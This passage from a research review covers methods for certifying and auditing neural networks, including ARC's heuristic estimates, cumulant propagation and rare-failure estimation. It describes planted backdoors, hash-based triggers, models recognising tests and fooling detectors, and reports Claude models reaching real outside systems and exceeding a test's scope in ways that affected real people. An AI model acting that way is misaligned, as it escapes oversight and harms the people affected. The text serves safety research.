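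Non-compounding has a short description in some trained networks. In Qwen3-32B, for example, Chen and colleagues found that later layers counteract errors from earlier layers. This description doesn't guarantee that errors won't compound, because it describes an average and failed at rare positions in the text. It also doesn't explain why training produced weights that behave this way.

Researchers can also change a trained network to make it easier to certify. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise that serves no purpose. For interference between useful parts of a network, he suggested replacing directions that happen to be nearly perpendicular with directions chosen systematically, so that the construction guarantees a limit on their overlaps. This could provide a short certificate for pairs of features, but for larger combinations, systematic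 constructions face the same barrier as certificates. According to Ding and colleagues, the only known construction that exceeds √M features reaches M^(1/2+ε), where ε is a small constant, while random matrices reach about M/log N.

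## Estimates that presume errors are independent

A proof has to rule out harmful coincidences even when they almost never occur, as with violations of the restricted isometry property in random matrices. The Alignment Research Center argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that this requirement makes provable guarantees unworkable for large networks.

The center (ARC) proposes heuristic estimates instead. It computes an estimate from the weights, presuming that quantities are unrelated, and revises it when someone points out structure that links them. ARC tried this on the network that finds the largest of four numbers. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but an estimate, unlike a proof's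 guarantee, can be too high.

### The presumption of independence

When nobody knows how two quantities X and Y are related, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, estimate the average of their product by the product of their averages:

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y]

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x being prime is independent of x + 2 being prime, then for x near N both are prime with probability about 1/ln²N. This predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100.

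There are in fact four pairs in that range. Chance alone can cause an error this large, and the method allows for it. The same argument fails more seriously when used to count primes that differ by 1. It predicts just as many pairs, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Anyone who notices this has to withdraw the estimate, however confident they were in it. Similar but milder corrections raise the estimate for twin primes by about 30%.

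Christiano and colleagues want to turn this way of reasoning into a procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. It should return the right value for a constant, and its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates for the terms. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments. It should also presume that two quantities are independent when no argument links them. They knew of no procedure with all six.

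A valid argument can make an estimate that presumes independent errors less accurate. Suppose a total contains two hidden biases, +5 and −5. The default estimate of zero for their combined effect is correct, but an argument that reveals only the first bias changes the estimate to 5. The estimate therefore depends on which arguments people happen to have found.

David Matolcsi, who worked at the center until January 2025, called the general problem enormous. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments, but nobody has written down formal rules for them like those for proofs. By 2025 the center had set this problem aside to focus on methods for neural networks.

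### Why cancellation needs no explanation

The square-root law requires the product of any two different errors to average zero. The presumption of independence assumes this by default when each error averages zero. For n such errors of size u, the default estimate of their total is therefore u√n, which we would raise only if we had a reason to, such as a correlation between the errors. In a proof, we would have to start from the worst-case total, nu, and justify anything smaller.

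The default estimate can predict large errors as well as small ones. It presumes that the error a layer adds is unrelated to the error it inherits, and that the inherited error is unrelated to the layer's weights. The inherited error is then multiplied by the layer's typical gain. For a random network with a gain of 1.2 per layer, the estimate predicts exponential growth, so this growth needs no further explanation.

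Errors smaller than the default estimate need an explanation. For Qwen3-32B, the default estimate would have been too high because the layers counteract inherited errors, as Chen and colleagues pointed out. For the largest-of-four network, it would have been too low because the remainders that looked like noise were not quite random.

### Surprise accounting

To judge whether an explanation is worth having, the Alignment Research Center uses a method called surprise accounting. It measures surprise in bits, so an event with a probability of 1/2 counts as one bit and an event with a probability of 1/1,024 as ten. The total is the sum of two parts:

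total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts the choices in the explanation that could have been different. The second part measures how unlikely the observation still is given the explanation.

The center's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Each half of the circuit combines the same inputs into a single value, and a final gate joins the two values. The circuit looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

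| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Noticing that the final gate is an OR gate, which gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits per output. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits, one for each of 15 pairs, and alone reduces the surprise by hardly more than that. But combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it implies that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other. One of the two halves is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise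 remains.

The same calculation applies to rounding errors. Suppose 50 errors are each +1 or −1. If all of them are +1, the surprise is 50 bits. The explanation that the hardware always rounds up takes only a bit or two to state and removes all 50. If the total lies between −7 and 7, which has a probability of 68%, the surprise is about half a bit. An explanation could remove no more than that, so there is no reason to look for one.

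### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) apply the presumption of independence to whole multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the fully connected networks of signal propagation theory. They draw the weights of a ReLU network at random with variance 2/n, keep them fixed, and estimate each output's average over inputs whose components are independent standard normal numbers. Signal propagation theory instead fixes the input and averages over the weights.

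The usual method is sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs. Cumulant propagation instead uses the weights to calculate the distribution of each layer's activations, without running the network on any input. It describes each distribution with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the activations' averages, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. A covariance measures how much two activations rise and fall together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero if the activations follow a joint normal distribution, so they measure departures from normality.

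The version that tracks the first two orders works as follows:

1. It starts with the inputs, which have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no covariances.
2. At each weight matrix W, it multiplies the list of averages by W, and replaces the table of covariances Σ by WΣWᵀ. This step is exact if the incoming values are.
3. At each ReLU, it presumes that the weighted sums h follow a joint normal distribution with these averages and covariances. It then calculates the average and variance of each neuron's output from a formula. To get the covariance of two outputs, it multiplies the covariance of the two sums by the share of inputs for which each neuron is active.
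4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every layer and returns the averages at the output.

In a network of width 256, each sum h in the first layer has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 2. After ReLU, the mean is 0.56 and the variance is 0.68. The covariance between two sums is typically about ±0.125. Each neuron is active for half of the inputs, so the method multiplies this covariance by ½ once for each of the two neurons, which gives ±0.031.

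The sums in the second layer have different averages, because each adds up the first layer's averages with its own random weights. A typical sum averages about 0.8 above or below zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. If its average is 0.8, the neuron is active for about 75% of inputs and its output averages about 0.97. The method's estimates therefore depend on the network's actual weights from the start.

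The method discards every cumulant above the second order, although ReLU creates such cumulants. It also discards all but the first term of the exact formula for covariances, which is an infinite series in powers of the covariance. For the typical pair above, the next term is 0.0006, or 2% of the first.

The same shortcut would underestimate the variance when a neuron is paired with itself. The first term gives 0.5, when the true value is 0.68, and widening the network does not reduce the difference. The method therefore calculates variances separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this step and a related correction, the error no longer shrank as the networks became wider.

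Assuming a normal distribution works because each sum has many terms with unrelated weights. The first layer's sums are exactly normal because the inputs are, so the method makes no error with a single hidden layer. In later layers it makes an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. Tracking cumulants up to a higher order K reduces this error further.

### The speed-up over sampling

For a fixed number of layers, the method's squared error is proportional to 1/n^K, where n is the width. Sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so it needs about n^K samples to match the method, and each sample takes about n² operations. The table leaves out constants and the effect of depth.

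| Highest order tracked, K | Squared error | Operations | Operations for sampling to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

From K = 3 upwards, these figures are for a version that stores the cumulants in compressed form, which saves a factor of n. For target errors of 1/n² or less, the guaranteed speed-up over sampling is a factor of n. This is smaller than some ratios in the table because K must be a whole number. For example, a target slightly below 1/n² already requires K = 3, which takes n³ operations, while sampling takes about n⁴.

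Wu and colleagues proved this only for polynomial activation functions, though they believe the proof extends to others. The guarantee also applies only to the average over random weights, so a few networks could have much larger errors.

The tests used ReLU networks of up to 256 neurons per layer, with about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With 4 hidden layers and width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of about ten million. In some cases they reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement that spreads the samples more evenly than random choice does, reduced the error of sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

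These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because nobody had optimised the code. It also performed poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants could even increase the error.

### Rare outputs

Sampling is weakest when estimating a small probability. To test this case, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in networks of width 256 with a threshold that gives 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3.

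They compared the method at K = 3 with sampling that used about as many operations, which allowed 5,695 samples. Once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695, sampling is worse than always guessing zero. It usually finds no cases, and when it finds one, its estimate is far too high. The new method's typical error was less than 30% even for probabilities 100 times lower, about 2 in a million.

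The researchers also used the samples to measure the mean and variance of the threshold's input, then computed the probability as if that input were normally distributed. This was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than the new method. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants, which have a large effect on the tail of a distribution. The new method remained the most accurate until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

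### How the method's own errors grow with depth

Cumulant propagation replaces the true distribution at each layer with a simplified one, so it has an approximation error of its own that passes through the later layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, relative to the variance of the output, its squared error is at most

c (L/n)^K

where L is the number of hidden layers and c depends only on K. In tests with up to 12 layers, the squared error did grow roughly as L^K.

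For K = 1, the error grows like a sum of independent errors, whose squares add. For larger K it grows faster, so it compounds, but as a power of depth rather than exponentially. The error in the formula depends on depth and width only through their ratio, so extra width reduces it. At width 256 and K = 3, going from 4 to 32 layers multiplies the squared error by 512. The sampling error does not grow with depth.

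In tests at width 256, the advantage over sampling shrank as depth increased. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 layers, they were worse than sampling once K reached 4. The number of operations in the compressed version also grows with the square of depth.

If depth grows in proportion to width, L/n stays constant and the formula no longer predicts any improvement in wider networks. Nobody knows whether an estimate from the weights can match sampling in that case. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the center's methods break down as depth grows, and invites others to improve them. The contest began in May 2026 with networks of width 256 and 8 layers. The next round, in June, used 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box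 Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Contestants may use any method, including sampling.

Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one, using cumulant propagation instead of sampling to calculate the loss, the quantity that training minimises. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Sampling errors are independent from one training step to the next and tend to cancel, whereas the errors of cumulant propagation are a bias that may push the weights in a similar direction at every step. The network also gradually loses the randomness the method relies on as it trains.

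### The matching sampling principle

The center believes that calculation from the weights can compete with sampling for every network, provided someone supplies the right explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states this as the matching sampling principle. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights θ there should be an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ. Given π, the estimator should meet three conditions for any tolerance ε:

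- It takes at most a constant times as long as running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is the average squared error of 1/ε² samples.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the structure of the network.

In this form, the explanation could just contain the answer. The center therefore adds a randomly chosen question, which is not known when the explanation is written, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over such questions.

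The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose the default estimate of a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. If there are a billion possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator raises its estimate only to 100 in a billion, because it keeps the default of 0 for the untested inputs. If the output is in fact always 1, the principle implies that a short explanation exists, and the estimator needs to be given that explanation.

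The center thinks such an estimator need not do worse than sampling, because a deviation too large for chance must come from structure. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 for half of all inputs, but does so for only 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal this. One possible cause is that several gates share the same inputs, which the explanation can include. Another is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then needs to include only which ten bits matter, and the estimator can try all the combinations itself.

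For random networks, the explanation can be empty because the randomly drawn weights can serve as the random question. Cumulant propagation can therefore work from the weights alone.

### Why trained networks need a long explanation

Training selects weights for their effect, so it can produce dependencies between activations that would be negligible in a random network. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third always equals the product of the first two. Each pair is uncorrelated, so a method that tracks only averages and covariances would treat all three as independent and estimate that their product averages 0, although the product is always 1.

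Tracking third-order cumulants would reveal this link, but a similar link could involve ten activations. A layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, far too many to check. An explanation could specify the one group that matters. The Alignment Research Center calls this information "advice" and hopes to update it at every training step as new structure forms.

The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. The center set this limit partly because it wants to find the explanation during training, using about as much compute as training itself. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain much more structure than its own size, which is the idea behind the no-coincidence conjecture. For a network with a trillion weights, Christiano expects one explanation with roughly a trillion numbers. The principle does not require anyone to understand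 the explanation, so it is compatible with the speculation by Gross and colleagues.

The estimator also does not have to check that the explanation is true. According to the Alignment Research Center, training might try many random settings of the weights and keep an unusually unlucky one. A process that watched the training could record this, but there may be no short proof of it from the weights. Verifying the explanation would multiply the estimator's running time by about the number of weights. The center considers that impractical and relies on the explanation coming from an honest record of training.

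One proposal is to describe a trained network as a typical draw from a more structured random distribution, so that a method for random networks works again. This is a form of compression, and ARC does not think the proposal works quite as first stated. In June 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* stated that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case in which structure has to be turned into advice.

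### What an explanation may take for granted

Matolcsi's main objection in 2025 was that some facts about a trained network have no explanation inside it. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text, and its weights do not contain the history behind that pairing. An explanation of the network therefore has to take some facts as given. But if it may also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, the explanation would miss a model that only pretends to behave well.

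Christiano replied in 2026 that the center had changed its position. It used to accept some facts about the computation itself as given, such as the value of a queen to a chess-playing network. It now aims to explain all of the computation and to accept only facts about the data that come from outside, preferably simple ones. One simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack", which takes up only a tiny part of a model's weights. But the fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation built from simple facts would not start from it.

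Matolcsi also doubted that a search for explanations would focus on relevant ones. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could waste its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to deception. Limiting the search to what the model has learned would require defining what counts as learned.

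Christiano answers that the search no longer has to choose which behaviours to explain. It should produce one explanation of the structure the model has learned, which should be enough to answer typical questions about the model. The explanation leaves out unstructured details, which the estimator handles by computing for longer. A very specific question may need extra advice. Christiano accepts that we must still choose which facts about the data to include, and proposes including whatever is needed to predict the model's training loss.

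These replies make the plan clearer but more ambitious, since the center now has to explain everything a network computes. They describe what a method should do, but the center has published a working method only for random networks. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, separates the plan into two bets. He thinks the first, that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding those explanations is not much harder than training the network. He gives about a 10% chance that the center achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

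## What this means for auditing safety properties

Nobody has a full explanation of a large trained network, so anyone who audits a language model today has to support a claim about the whole network with an explanation of only part of it. The auditor can assume the worst about the unexplained part, presume that it is random, or test the network on samples.

Suppose a model produces a harmful output whenever its score for that output rises above a threshold. An auditor understands the main part of the calculation, which on its own would always put the score 6 units below the threshold. The unexplained remainder consists of 10,000 contributions. Each one raises or lowers the score by 0.01, depending on the input, and the auditor doesn't know which way.

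### Assuming the worst

If all 10,000 contributions raise the score, they add 100 units, so the auditor can't rule out the harmful output on any input. If a better explanation left fewer than 600 contributions, they would add less than 6 units even if they all raised the score. The audit could then claim that no input leads to the harmful output.

If the explanation behind a proven limit on harmful output is mistaken, the limit becomes looser but still holds, because the proof allows for whatever the explanation misses. The limit can still be wrong if the proof assumes exact arithmetic but the hardware rounds, or if the definition of harmful output leaves out something harmful.

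Compact proofs have mostly concerned average accuracy, which matters little to someone worried about rare disasters. Gross told Filan that the proofs are easy to adapt to rare failures. They already divide the inputs into cases and give a bound for each, so an auditor can weight the worrying cases more heavily, or count the inputs on which the model might fail. The same proof strategy works, but the bounds may be much worse.

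### Presuming randomness

If the contributions are unrelated, the square-root law gives a typical total of 0.01 × √10,000, or 1 unit. The harmful output requires a total above 6 units, which has a chance of about one in a billion if the total follows a bell curve.

This estimate assumes that the inputs are chosen without regard to the weights and that the contributions are unrelated. Even a correlation of 0.001 between every pair of contributions would invalidate it, raising the typical total to 3.3 units and the chance of the harmful output to about 3.5%.

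A mistaken explanation is more harmful here than in a proof, because the auditor presumes that any structure it misses is random. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

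### Testing on samples

The auditor can also run the model on many inputs and count the failures. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN), which drops to 5% when pN is about 3. An auditor who sees no failures in N runs can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that p is below about 3/N.

A million test runs with no harmful outputs are still consistent with a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce 3,000 harmful outputs daily. Supporting an upper limit of one in a billion on the failure rate would take about three billion runs with no harmful outputs.

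Testing doesn't rely on the explanation, so its results hold even if the explanation is wrong. But the limit on the failure rate applies only to inputs like those in the sample, and only to failures the auditor notices. If the auditor's detector catches half of all failures, the limit on the total failure rate doubles from 3/N to 6/N.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that was incomplete at first. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real outside systems, and found three. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious.

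All four incidents in the 481 million transcripts happened in tests that one outside partner had built, and in which a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The average over all transcripts, about one in 120 million, therefore gives almost no idea of the risk in those conditions.

The rate was far higher in another set-up. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

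The three treatments give different results depending on what the remainder is really like:

| The 10,000 contributions | True failure rate | Assume the worst | Presume randomness | A million test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 in a billion | No guarantee | 1 in a billion | Almost certainly clean |
| Correlation of 0.001 between all pairs | 3.5% | No guarantee | 1 in a billion | About 35,000 failures |
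| Unrelated, except that 1,000 of them all raise the score on 1 input in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | No guarantee | 1 in a billion | Clean in 9 cases out of 10 |

Testing quickly exposes the weak correlation in the second row, which the presumption of randomness misses. Neither method is likely to find the problem in the third row. On the rare inputs in that row, the 1,000 aligned contributions add 10 units, and the other 9,000 typically change the total by less than 1, so the model almost always fails.

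### Rare inputs on which the remainder lines up

The third row describes the main risk for any audit that leaves some contributions unexplained. Contributions that behave like noise on ordinary inputs may point in the same direction on rare ones.

This can happen by chance. Training corrects errors that affect performance on the training data, so it does little to control the remainder on inputs that rarely appear in that data. The largest-of-four network may be a mild example, since its remainder was larger than chance would predict, apparently where it did little harm.

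Someone who controls the training data or the weights can deliberately plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the input. An attacker can also exploit quantisation error by preparing a model that behaves well until someone rounds its weights.

A model might also develop a trigger without anyone planting it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that checks every input for signs of the current year. It behaves exactly as its developers want until 2032, then does something completely different. Testers could feed it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies and infer that it was being tested.

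In an extreme case, a model might misbehave only when a cryptographic hash of its input begins with a long row of zeros. A hash function turns any input into a string of digits that is quick to compute but very hard to work backwards from, so testers would have no practical way to find an input that triggers the misbehavior, even if they knew the rule.

Even truly random contributions don't protect against someone who searches for bad inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. If one in a billion fails, that is 10^491 failing prompts.

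### Changing the network

To check whether the unexplained part of the weights is only noise, an auditor can replace it with random numbers of the same typical size and test the network again. If performance drops, the unexplained part contained something the network was using. If performance holds up, the original network could still have a rare trigger, because this test also covers only ordinary inputs.

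The altered network is safer than the original in this respect, because its remainder is random by construction and any trigger hidden there is gone. The developer could release this version, and the one-in-a-billion estimate would then rest on a known fact about how the weights arose. The estimate would still not cover inputs that someone chose after seeing the new weights.

Replacement may rarely work. In preliminary tests on networks that do modular addition, Gross and colleagues found that it hurt more as the explanations got shorter, much as assuming the worst did. They concluded that few explanations have a truly structureless remainder and still can't be turned into a good proof. If that is right, proofs often fail because the explanation is incomplete, and the difficulty of bounding pure noise matters less than their first paper suggested.

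A related idea is to add random noise to every activation, during both training and use, so that the network can't rely on any signal weaker than the noise. This works against a mechanism that depends on one faint signal, but not against one that depends on the combined effect of many. In the example, noise of 0.01 in each contribution changes the total by about 1 unit, while 1,000 aligned contributions still add 10.

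Fine-tuning the network to shrink the remainder could lead to a guarantee. If it made every contribution 17 times smaller, all 10,000 together could add at most 5.9 units, and the worst-case proof would succeed. This is a far larger reduction than good average behaviour requires, because the typical total is already small. Fine-tuning also can't remove contributions that matter elsewhere, such as interference from features the model needs for other tasks.

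Choosing directions systematically, as Gross proposes, would limit this interference. In 4,096 dimensions, a known algebraic construction gives about 8 million directions whose overlaps never exceed 1/64, which is roughly the typical overlap of random directions. If each feature present has a strength of 1, no combination of fewer than 384 features can add 6 units to the score.

The difficulty is getting a trained network to use such directions without losing what it has learned. Gross said he imagined doing this and making similar changes to other parts of the network that happen to work on average. He told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs, but no one has shown that these changes work in a large model.

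### Checking a random part of the remainder

Filan proposed a way to check products of matrices, such as the four remainders in the largest-of-four network, with less computation. An auditor could calculate a few randomly chosen entries, rather than the whole product, and see whether they are small. The randomness comes from the auditor's choice of entries, so the check doesn't depend on the weights being random and is safer if someone has chosen them to deceive.

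Each entry takes little computation. The auditor multiplies one row of the first matrix by the second and third matrices in turn, then by one column of the fourth. If 300 random entries were all small, the 3/N rule would limit the share of large ones to 1%, or about 41 of the full product's 4,096 entries.

Those 41 entries could still matter, because each one affects particular inputs. Testing on samples has the same weakness. Gross liked the idea but had not worked out the details, including how to combine samples from several network paths that share matrices. Nonlinear functions between the matrices would again be an obstacle.

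Gross would like to prove what he can about the structured parts of a network and use random or sampling-based estimates for the rest. The overall result would no longer be a proof, but it would rely on weaker reasoning for only part of the network.

### Estimating rare failures

An auditor who knows how a failure happens may be able to estimate its probability without observing it. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

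The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If all three are signs that the year is 2032, they occur together, and the true probability could be as high as one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

Hilton and colleagues tested several methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers and roughly a million weights. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the model's first choice for the next token being a particular one, such as "tree". They picked tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and ran each model about a billion times to find the true rates. Each method could use only the computation needed for about 100,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually find no examples.

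The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs likely to cause the event more often than normal and gives them less weight to compensate. An input drawn 1,000 times more often than normal counts for a thousandth as much. One version made promising tokens more likely at each position. Another changed the input token by token, guided by how strongly each change should affect the output.

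The best method based on the model's internal activations came second. It ran the model on a set of inputs, split each final activation vector into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part, so 1,000 runs gave a million artificial cases. A sorting trick avoided checking them one at a time. The method assumes the two parts are independent. Fitting a bell curve to the activations ranked at the bottom with plain sampling, because the curve matched ordinary cases but not the rare ones that matter here.

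These results don't show which approach would work in an audit. The second-placed method used only the last layer, so it was a weak test of how much can be learned from a network's internals. Accuracy also varied widely between kinds of input. Importance sampling needs some signal of which inputs are closer to causing the event, and a trigger based on a hash function provides none. Cumulant propagation uses every layer and estimates the probabilities of rare outputs well, but so far only in random networks.

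Hilton hopes that good estimates would make triggers easier to find. Testers who can't write a convincing article from 2032 could randomise details, such as the president's name, so that the model classifies at least a few of the articles as real. The estimator might then detect that three neurons respond to three different details and that the model would misbehave if all three fired together, even if no one has found an input that makes them do so. Developers could train the model to lower the estimated probability of misbehaviour while searching for inputs that raise it.

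Such a plan also needs a reliable way to recognise a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center expects that a model smarter than its detector could learn to fool the detector. An audience member objected that real disasters would probably involve long interactions, not a single input. Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to follow the model over many steps, including any programs it runs, and called this "scarily ambitious".

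### How developers audit models now

Current audits of large models rely mostly on tests, monitoring and judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The company claims that severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, citing its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its test results.

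Anthropic makes a weaker claim about hidden misalignment that depends on context, the kind a rare trigger would cause. It argues that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, in which case test results would be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. The company raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

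METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

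Such audits also have no agreed standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verification is premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to pass that test.

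A complete explanation of a model's mechanisms would leave none of its computation unexplained, but the largest interpretability teams have moved away from this goal. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had spent the past year shifting towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, and the need to investigate real incidents had grown. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

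Anthropic's team has had more success translating activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it.

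These descriptions also leave a remainder, the difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. As with sparse autoencoders, there is no reason to assume this error is random. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools on its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

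### Is average-case assurance enough?

Some researchers think that good evidence about typical behaviour is enough to assess most of the danger. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) records a discussion of whether the main threat comes from AI systems that consistently pursue large unintended goals or from systems that do so only very rarely. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a participant, thought that consistent misalignment accounted for most of the risk. Tests on ordinary inputs have a good chance of finding consistent misalignment, unless the model hides it. Cotton-Barratt accepted that rare misalignment could make a world with consistently misaligned AI considerably more likely, but doubted, without much confidence, that it would more than double the chance.

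A failure rate of a few in a million may be tolerable, because many failures are reversible and a developer who monitors a model can find them and fix the cause. If auditors demanded proof, they could say nothing about any large model. Gross and colleagues themselves expect that guarantees will have to move from the worst case to the average case, and see heuristic estimates as a promising way to do this.

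RohanS takes the opposite view of the risk. He thinks AI systems already behave roughly as intended on the vast majority of inputs and will probably continue to do so up to early superintelligence. Even if they do, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10%, because of what they might do on the few remaining inputs. He gave himself about a 20% chance of changing his mind on this within six months.

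An average also applies only to the kind of inputs it was measured on. Hilton's main reason for studying tiny probabilities is that they can rise sharply when conditions change, as they would for his imaginary model in 2032. Attackers look for inputs that cause failures, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. In each case, running more tests of the same kind lowers the 3/N limit but doesn't make it more relevant to the changed conditions.

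The average-case argument is strongest for harms that people can notice and reverse, under conditions close to those tested. It is weak where a single failure could be catastrophic, and more capable models can do more damage in a single run. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted that Anthropic's models posed a low risk mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and this reason will become weaker as models become more capable.
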